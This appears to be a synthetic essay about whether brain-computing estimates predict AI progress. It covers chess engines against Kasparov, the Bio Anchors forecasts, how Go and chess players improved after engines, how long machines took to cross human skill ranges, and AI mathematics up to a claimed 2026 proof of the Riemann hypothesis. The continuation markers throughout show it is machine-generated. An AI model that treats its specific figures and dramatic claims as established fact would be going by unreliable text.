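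The fraction therefore measures how much computing the best chess program tried so far needs, relative to an estimate of the brain's capacity. It doesn't measure what share of Kasparov's neurons were idle. If he used 1 per cent of his brain's capacity for chess, the program did the same work with about 1/15,000 as much computing as that part of his brain. If he used his whole brain, the figure would be 1/1,500,000. The overall fraction is the same in both cases, and more games against machines couldn't show which is right.

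The 68 MIPS figure leaves out the computing used to develop Stockfish. A 486 could have run Stockfish 8 in 1994, but developing the program took more computing power than a 486 could provide. Monroe and colleagues report that Stockfish's developers use thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the number of these tests as a measure of research effort. A contributor to *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion, calls the testing network "effectively a supercomputer cluster" and argues that Stockfish wouldn't exist if its developers had only had phones to work on. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano writes that large computers also produced some of the knowledge built into modern engines, such as opening books and endgame tables.

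For the neural networks, the cost of preparation is easier to count. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor labelling moves for Ruoss and colleagues. Their network then went through 41 billion training examples, as many as it would evaluate in well over a billion moves of play. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself. With about 200 positions a game and 600 positions searched per move, those games required:

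500 million × 200 × 600 = 6 × 10^13 positions

The finished network needs to evaluate only one position to choose a move.

Kasparov also had to develop his skill. He had studied chess since childhood and learned openings and endgames that generations of players had worked out before him. A fair comparison would count preparation on both sides or on neither. Moravec's calculation leaves it out on both, so it is a reasonable comparison of what playing takes, but we can learn little from it about how much computing it takes to become that good.

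### Can a brain redirect its capacity to chess?

Someone could object that most of the brain's computing was never available for chess. Moravec credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else, because its chess chips were wired for one job. If its owners had used it to forecast the weather, it would have been misleading to say that they were using only one three-thousandth of its capacity, because the rest could not forecast weather at all. Similarly, the cells that keep a player upright may have no way to help find a checkmate. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord, the same could be true of most of Kasparov's neurons.

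The parallel is imperfect because a brain, unlike Deep Blue's chips, can change its wiring. Chess players learn to recognise positions through training, and the mental calculator Rüdiger Gamm seemed to do arithmetic partly with brain areas that other people did not use for it. Practice therefore makes some of the brain's capacity useful for tasks it couldn't help with at first.

Both points are probably right about different parts of the brain. The machine figures don't show how much tissue practice can recruit, which is the practical question, but they do show that a shortage of computing is very unlikely to keep a beginner from playing like Kasparov. Even if practice could redirect only one part in 100,000 of Moravec's 100 million MIPS, that would be 1,000 MIPS, fifteen times what Stockfish 8 needed.

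### Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

The result matters for forecasts that assume AI will match people when computers match the brain. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum for any particular task, and for chess the minimum seems to be far lower. The size of this surplus seems to vary greatly from task to task. On Moravec's figures, a person doing deliberate arithmetic achieves about 1 part in 10^14 of the brain's capacity, and Kasparov playing chess achieved about 1 part in 10^6. There is no surplus for detecting edges and movement, but only because Moravec used that task to set the scale. Nobody knows how large the surplus is for scientific research or running a company.

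A forecaster who waited for a machine with 100 million MIPS before expecting a computer chess champion would have been only five to seven years late, because a factor of 30 is about five doublings and computers were doubling in power every 12 to 18 months. The smaller fraction would have led to a prediction that was too early. Home computers had 68 MIPS by 1994, but no program of the time could use them to match Kasparov at the slow pace of championship games. Moravec's 1/30 was the more useful number for predicting when a machine would match people at a task, because the first machine to do so is unlikely to be the most efficient one possible.

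Moravec expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030. His forecast has held up fairly well. Carlsmith noted that by 2020 a chip that could do about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000. But hardware was only part of the problem. In comments published with Moravec's essay, Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that they thought depended on knowledge, and there was no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow computing speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and a great deal of accumulated knowledge.

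In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra published a more elaborate forecast, which includes the computing needed for training. Training can take far more computing than use. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but 10^19 to train. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computing the brain does, then how much training a neural network of that power would need. She then reduced the total to allow for expected improvements in algorithms, and worked out when somebody could afford it. She also tried other starting points, including all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. The forecast centred on the 2050s for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

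That date now looks much too late. In 2026 Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices quite well. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Together with hardware and spending, this made the effective computing available for training grow 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she expected. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. When a later analyst put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030.

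Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general AI. Alexander argues that AlexNet's performance was an easy target by then, with less room for improvement than the hardest tasks. A more efficient program also undid Moravec's chess argument. In both cases, better algorithms could change the conclusion even if the estimate of the brain's computing power stayed the same.

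Critics disagree about whether the brain was a useful starting point. Alexander thinks Cotra's approach held up. Her highest and lowest starting points roughly cancelled out, and the model gives nearly the same date if it uses only the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, praised her model but replaced its biology-based figures with his own.

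## Go and chess players after machines surpassed them

Go and chess offer a test of whether the best players already played as well as a human brain can. Machines overtook the champions in both games and then became cheap enough for almost any player to learn from. Learning from a program doesn't add neurons to a player's brain, so if the best players had already reached the brain's limit, better teaching should not have improved their moves.

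### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Professionals had long learned from one another because computers played too poorly to help them improve. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Within about a year, players could run similar programs themselves.

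Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, to estimate each side's chance of winning:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

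If KataGo's move would give a player a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

For 66 years the average barely changed, and then it rose sharply after 2016. The analysis compares players with themselves, so the arrival of stronger newcomers doesn't explain the rise. Shin and colleagues also picked out the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody had played before. Measured against ordinary moves before AlphaGo, the averages were:

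| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| The move that first left known play | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to a lead of about 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. KataGo's estimates are based on very strong play from then on, so a human with that lead would win less often than estimated.

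Professionals' new moves improved most. Before machines surpassed human players, a professional's move that left known play was 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. Players also began to leave known play earlier in the game.

They might simply have memorised what the machines did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
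- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the record. Moves 21 to 50 still got better.
- Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, which is where a memorised line would run out.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between machines to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in new human moves hardly changed, so players were not mostly repeating openings that a machine had already played.

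These tests make it unlikely that players memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorising smaller patterns. Much of the early fighting in Go takes place in the corners, where a player can use a memorised sequence even if the whole-board position is new. Still, choosing the right pattern for a new position is also a large part of what chess experts do.

A study of South Korean Go players gives stronger evidence that the machines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes this earlier study by Shin's group, in which players doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. Soldiers probably also had less time to practise, so access may not be the whole explanation.

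The timing also suggests that the programs, rather than AlphaGo's match, improved professional play. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, Choi and colleagues found that professional play stayed about the same until a free program appeared in early 2017, then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise suggests that players learn more from seeing a program's reasoning than from seeing only its moves. Players with their own copy of a program could check what would have happened if they had played somewhere else.

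| Level | Go |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Professionals choose KataGo's move about 40% of the time in the first 60 moves |
| Own best | Unknown, but the same professionals gained about 0.6 points a move after 2016 |
| Demonstrated ceiling | A rating of almost 4000, on a scale separate from chess |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | Unknown, but above the 5000 that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, exceeded |

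A gap of 1,000 points means that the best human would average about one point in 300 games against the machine.

### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Chess players had machines to train with much earlier. In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka compared tournament players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with those in the Soviet Union, where they were practically unavailable until 1989. Western players gained about 11 Elo points relative to Soviet players, which raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.5 to 0.516 points a game. The estimate includes players who didn't own a computer, so the effect on those who trained with one was presumably larger.

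The difference between the regions faded after 1989, as one would expect if computers had caused it. But much else changed for Soviet players in those years, including how easily they could travel. Differences within each region are better evidence. The gains went to players who were weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. Players in countries with few tournaments also benefited more, which suggests that the computers made up for a shortage of human opponents.

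Playing against chess computers did not fully replace practice against people. Players with access to the computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that these players had too little practice at exploiting human lapses, because computers don't lose concentration.

Early chess computers were therefore no use to champions, so Western access to them is not evidence about the demonstrated ceiling. Champions should have started to benefit once programs approached their own strength. The best program on public sale reached a rating of 2712 in 2002, roughly Kasparov's rating in 1985, and 2872 in 2006, close to Carlsen's highest.

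### Four decades of elite chess

Bilalić and colleagues used a recent version of Stockfish to check more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they analysed the moves of the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the 20 best under 20 years old, the 20 best over 65, and their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which elite players usually know by heart, and everything after move 60.

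They say elite play mostly improved steadily over the four decades, but their curves are less even. The top 20 stayed at about the same level until the middle or late 1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. This fits Gaessler and Piezunka's finding fairly well, since the improvement came as engines approached and passed the champions. In a search for sudden changes, only the juniors showed a convincing jump, around 1999. The over-65s seemed to jump in the mid-2010s, but the data included few of their games from earlier years.

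It is hard to say how much of this the engines caused. The accuracy of the top 20 had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. Home computers also gave players large databases of games, and the internet spread games and analysis. Under any of these explanations, players learned more chess with the same kind of brain.

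Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of moves on which the top 20 players agreed with the engine rose by only about 2 per cent. Strittmatter and colleagues had reported a rise of more than 8 per cent over the same period, but they studied only world champions and their opponents. Cosmos' *technology helps make better chess players* reports that, in their data, younger generations played better overall and peaked sooner. The record for the youngest grandmaster also fell, from 15 years and 6 months, set by Bobby Fischer in 1958, to 12 years and 4 months.

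Neural-network engines produced no further jump in the best players' performance. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and changed his style, giving up pieces more readily for a long-term advantage. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but by Stockfish's measure he had played slightly better in 2012 and 2013. Top players and juniors both played worse in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter games and the pandemic may have been responsible, but they have no firm explanation.

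An earlier version of the research reached a different conclusion. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (2024), Bilalic and Vaci analysed 2.8 million moves and reported two marked improvements, one in the late 1990s and another after neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. They thought adult elite players had benefited considerably from the new engines. The larger study does not explain why the second improvement is missing from its results, and its introduction still mentions both. The earlier version is only an abstract and gives no methods, so the cause could be the additional games, a different measure of quality or a different statistical test. The larger study deserves more weight because it has four times as many moves and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

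Two differences help explain the contrast with Go. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best Go program before the new generation had a rating of only 2000, about half that of the best human. Within a year or two, Go players went from having no useful program to learn from to having one far stronger than they were. The best chess players had already spent a decade with engines they could not beat, so they had less to learn from a stronger one. They also had less room to improve, since some averaged 97 per cent accuracy over a year.

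### Improvement that ratings don't show

Champions' Elo ratings are not a reliable measure of whether their play has improved, because a rating depends only on results against other players. Someone rated 2000 should average 0.76 points a game against someone rated 1800. If both improve by the same amount, they will still average 0.76 and 0.24, and neither rating will move.

Draws give a way around this, because strong players draw more often than weak ones. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examined 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Before the pandemic, 24 per cent were draws. From September 2021 onwards, 28 per cent were, although the median rating had fallen slightly, from 1951 to 1928. The increase was just as large when the same two people met again with the same colours, so a change in who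 was playing doesn't explain it.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove then worked out which rating before the pandemic would have produced the same pattern of draws as a rating R after it:

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × R

| Rating after September 2021 | Equivalent before March 2020 | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 |

They suggest that the cause was Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020 and the first Stockfish version to use a neural network. Their data contain only results, not moves or who used an engine, so other changes during the pandemic could have contributed. Players may have trained more while tournaments were closed. Some of the extra draws could also come from caution rather than skill.

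The formula does agree with the study of elite players in one respect, because the gain it implies shrinks as ratings rise. If the line continued beyond the ratings it was fitted to, the gain would reach zero at about 2690, close to the level of the world's top 20, for whom Bilalić and colleagues found no gain from the new engines.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best chess players may have stopped improving because they had learned everything a human can use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this by looking for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

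They treated a concept as a direction in the long list of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest vector v that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Here z is the network's list of numbers for the position reached at that step. Many vectors found this way are useless or stand for ideas people already have, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

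In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would be losing without the pawn on h6.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

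| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since changes this varied imply at least 0.3, but the gain would probably still be statistically significant with the larger value.

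A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions, although the researchers did run that comparison on the AI students. The champions may just have learned that these puzzles had strange answers and looked for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level search for hidden ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. It gives some reason to think that even world champions still have ideas to learn, but the researchers did not test whether the champions won more games afterwards.

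### Knowledge, memorisation or a larger pool

The improvements could mean that players understood the game better, that they memorised more openings or that the top players came from a larger pool of people. Only the last explanation would be consistent with the idea that earlier champions had reached the brain's limit. Even memorising more openings would show that the human brain had room for knowledge those champions lacked.

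A larger pool of players could raise the ratings of the best chess players considerably. If ability follows a bell curve, the twentieth best of 10,000 players is 2.88 standard deviations above average, and the twentieth best of 100,000 is 3.54. Bilalić and colleagues put the standard deviation of ratings at 300 to 350 points, so a tenfold larger pool would raise the twentieth-best player's rating by about 200 points or more without any better teaching. This is an upper estimate, because the most talented people are likely to start playing first. Their study compares a different top 20 each year, so it can't rule out a larger pool as the explanation. Pool size matters much less for Go, where the same professionals improved, or for the chess players who drew more often against the same opponents.

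Memorisation is harder to separate from understanding in chess. Leaving out the first ten moves doesn't remove all of an elite player's preparation, which can run much deeper, and good preparation also leads to positions that are easier to play well. The improvement in Go after move 20 is better evidence that people learned something they could apply to new positions.

A lack of knowledge had therefore at least partly limited how well people played Go, and the same is probably true of chess before the 1990s. But Choi and colleagues found that the improvement in professional Go levelled off in less than two years, after a total gain of about two percentage points, while the machines remained far ahead. Elite chess has shown no clear improvement since the early 2010s. Among chess players in general, the draw rate was still rising by about 0.7 percentage points a year up to late 2023.

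A plateau below the engines' level could reflect a real human limit, because an engine can follow millions of lines of play and a person, who follows one at a time, can't match that through study. The plateau could also reflect how players learn from engines, which provide the right move without an explanation. Young Go players improved considerably more than older ones, so professionals who have trained with these programs since childhood may yet raise the top level of human play again.

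## How long machines take to pass through the range of human skill

Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion level. AI went from failing most high school math contest problems to earning gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in under six years. Forecasters want to know which pace is normal, because it determines how much warning people would have after a machine matches an ordinary person and before one surpasses everybody.

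Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that the range of human intelligence is tiny. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew a line with a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched near the left end. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences between them, and that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be far to the right.

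Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between brain designs and gives no dates. Alexander explained on Slate Star Codex what the essay's claim could mean for forecasts. Someone who expects AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030 might predict that it will reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could reach Einstein's level the day after it reaches the average person's.

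Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, looked at people's performance rather than the design of their brains. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Runners' bodies, like human brains, have nearly identical designs, so a similar design doesn't guarantee similar performance.

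### The crossing times and their end points

Grace and her colleagues then worked out how long machines had taken to cross the human range on particular tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo 800, by 1957 | Above Elo 2882, in 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | 30 kyu, before 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, in 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 |
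| StarCraft | Beginner, in 1998 | High professional | About 21 |
| Naming what is in ImageNet photographs | 81% right, in 2012 | 94.9% right, in 2015 | 3 |

In chess, the date when machines reached the top of the human range is much better established than the date when they reached the bottom. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a 1957 program that a graph in Moravec's book *Robot* shows at about 800, but Grace could not find the source of that number. Another graph, also without sources, shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, higher than even the 2882 that Carlsen reached in 2014. Ending at Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would give 40 years, but Grace did not use that date because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger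 overall.

On these figures, programs gained 2,102 rating points in 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. Ratings from games between programs may not be comparable with human ones, but there is no sign that progress slowed or sped up around the level of human champions.

In Go, beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. Strong amateurs climb through the dan grades, and professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to nine. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about their strength. The first program dates from 1968, so programs could have taken 30 to 49 years to cross the range from beginner to top professional. The end of that period is clearer, because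 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him.

Progress in Go was very uneven. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go therefore supports Grace if we measure from beginner level, and Yudkowsky if we measure from professional level.

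Machines crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, but the end points of that range are also the least reliable. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into categories, and the task is to name the right one of 1,000 in five guesses. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the "untrained" level comes from five people, the researchers and a few friends, who took the test. They scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. They had no time limit, so each score depended partly on how long that person was willing to search the categories.

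On ImageNet, the best program of 2010 got 71.8 per cent of images right, which was worse than all five people. AlexNet got 84.7 per cent in 2012 and beat the median person but not the best one. The top of the range was a single trained person who got 94.9 per cent, and a network narrowly beat that in 2015 with 95.5 per cent. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues later tested five trained people more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, and found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of them. By that measure, the crossing took eight years, from 2012 to 2020, instead of three. People were still ahead on the 590 categories that are objects.

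The estimates for the other two games are rougher still. StarCraft came with a built-in computer opponent in 1998, but *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) notes that this opponent could see information hidden from human players. For draughts, AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years, although a program could challenge a respectable amateur by 1952 and none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994.

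### Why chess took so long

Early chess programs examined every line of play to a certain depth, and each extra move of depth multiplied the work many times. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that exponential growth in computing power therefore increases depth only at a steady rate.

Over the history of chess programs, a tenfold increase in computing went with about 242 extra Elo points. At that rate, gaining 2,102 points would take nearly nine tenfold increases, or 29 doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, that is 29 to 43 years, which roughly matches the time it actually took. The 242 figure comes from the same history, so this isn't an independent prediction, but it suggests the crossing was slow because of how programs played chess and how fast hardware improved.

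A better program needs much less added computation to cross the same range. In the experiment that slowed down Stockfish 8, four doublings of thinking time raised the engine's rating from about 1900, the level of a good club player, to about 2800. At the historical rate of improvement, hardware would provide an equivalent speedup in four to six years.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. One possible explanation, which he took from Grace, is harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people's brains will always differ in how well they work. Matthew Barnett's essay *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* compares this to taking 100 identical machines and breaking a different random part in each. Some stop, some slow down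 and some carry on as before, although their designs are still almost the same.

Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. Mutations can account for differences between people, but he found it hard to believe that those differences could be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

He also considered whether machines stay in the human range for so long because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars already judged distances and reacted better than people, but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road. The average of these abilities could easily fall between a bad driver's and a good one's, but he was puzzled that the average should land in the human range so often.

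Another commenter pointed out in reply that people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody arranges a spreadsheet-compiling match between a person and a computer. The data on crossing times have the same bias. Grace acknowledged that most of her examples were board games and that she hadn't looked into arithmetic. She would probably have found a very short crossing there, since the first electronic computers could already calculate far faster than any person.

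The range of human skill may be vast. Alexander imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimp's score and kept gaining four points a year, it would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot's score to Einstein's.

He looked for support in brain sizes. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps' brains range from 275 to 500. He concluded that the smallest human brain was about as far from the largest as from a chimp's. That is generous to his case, because the men's brains differ by at most 450 cubic centimetres, while the smallest is at least 550 larger than a chimp's. As he acknowledged, brain size is also a weak guide to ability. But if he is right about the range, evolution got from something like a chimp to Einstein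 quite quickly, which raises the worry that intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

### Testing the hardware explanation

The remaining explanation, illustrated by the Minecraft analogy, is that brains are built for other tasks and have to imitate a chess computer. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that people evolved to chase deer and argue over the meat, and compared Einstein's physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of jello.

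If weak players use little of their brain's power on an unnatural task such as chess, and champions use much more, the range of human skill at that task should be wide. The range should be narrow for natural tasks such as vision, because everyone should already be using their brain well for them. A machine would then need decades to cross the human range in chess but could cross it quickly in vision.

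Machines took between about 20 and 50 years to pass through the range of human skill in four games, and three to eight years in recognising photographs. But the people at the bottom of the two ranges are not comparable. An adult who is new to ImageNet has been looking at things for decades and only has to learn the categories, while someone with a chess rating of 800 has barely played. If the bottom of the range in vision were a newborn baby, that range would be wide too.

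Machines also passed through the human range on these tasks in different periods. They did so on ImageNet after 2012, when researchers had begun training large neural networks on fast graphics chips. In the same few years, programs for Go, which is as unnatural a task for people as chess, went from losing to every professional to beating the champion.

Handling objects is a better test of how quickly machines cross the human range, because it is a natural task that doesn't depend on a lifetime of schooling. AI Impacts judged that robots were still in the slow, fumbling part of that range, and that nobody expected them to leave it soon. Progress through the human range has also been slow in driving, although much of the variation among drivers comes from lapses rather than differences in ability.

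Even a clean split between natural and unnatural tasks would have proved little. Grace warned that people would vary in skill whether or not intelligence is hard to build, so we can learn little about that difficulty from their variation. Her extreme example is a brain-dead person, whose brain has much the same structure as a healthy one. Nobody would conclude that an AI at that person's level was close to the level of a healthy person. For the same reason, her data can't be used to predict how long machines will take to pass through the human range on the next task, though they are evidence against the claim that machines always do so quickly.

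### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Research mathematics is about as unnatural as a task can be. If the hardware explanation is right, it should have one of the widest ranges of human skill, and machines should have taken a very long time to cross that range.

In March 2021, language models were still below the range of human skill in contest mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The best language model tested solved 6.9 per cent of them. Six university students were given an hour to solve 20 of the problems, calculating by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, three others solved 13, 14 and 15, and the two best solved 18 each. One of those two had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship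 for school students, and lost marks only through arithmetic slips.

| Level | Twenty MATH problems in an hour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | 8 right, for a student who dislikes mathematics |
| Own best | Unknown for that student |
| Demonstrated ceiling | 18 right |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | 20 right |

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10^35 parameters, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3, to reach even 40 per cent. They concluded that progress would take new algorithms rather than larger models, and they were right that the approach had to change. In 2021, models did worse if they wrote out their reasoning before answering, but models that reason in writing later became the strongest at mathematics.

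| Date | What AI did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Solved 6.9% of the MATH problems | The weakest of six students solved 40% |
| July 2024 | Scored 28 of 42 points at the IMO | Silver medal |
| July 2025 | Scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO | Gold medal, which goes to the top twelfth |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow | Nobody had solved it |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody had proved it in 167 years |

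The silver medal went to two specialised programs from Google DeepMind. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) notes that they received each problem already translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By 2025 a small general model from OpenAI that was allowed to run code could score 99.5 per cent on that year's AIME, one of the exams American students take on the way to the IMO. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports this result and another model's score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, the same contest in which Grace had found that a third of entrants scored zero.

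Even then, many people expected research to remain out of reach for some time. In April 2026 *Riemann-Bench* still described the distance between contest problems and professional research as "vast". Five months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its agents had found in 88 hours. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses how much human research preceded the solution.

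On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code long. The next day, Lean users certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog, after running it through several independent checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reached the same result on his university's computers.

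AI went from the MATH dataset to the Riemann hypothesis in five years and eight months, about a ninth of the time chess took. IMO gold medallists are exceptional. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) counts 11 of them among the 34 people who since 1990 have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But medallists still need years of study before they can do research, and AI covered the stretch from an IMO gold medal to the Riemann hypothesis even faster, in 16 months. At their average pace, chess programs would have gained 57 Elo points in that time, enough to score 0.58 points a game against a formerly equal opponent.

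The end point is less clear in mathematics than in chess because Alpöge and Claude worked together. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which is a narrower skill than mathematics as a whole. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results.

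Understanding these proofs can take a while. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI models. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long, and he was still taking thirteen steps on trust from the computer-checked version. Alexander's idea of mixed sub-abilities seems to fit mathematics well. AI is now better than the best people at finding proofs, but it may not be better at choosing which questions are worth asking.

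### General training and faster investment

A general language model starts with a great advantage over the chess programs of the 1950s, because it learns from textbooks, worked solutions and research papers. In an early sign of how much this helps, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model trained on millions of exercises, many with worked solutions, did about as well on the MATH benchmark as a model 130 times larger that hadn't seen them. Both solved only about 5 per cent of the problems, so we can't conclude much from this about harder mathematics.

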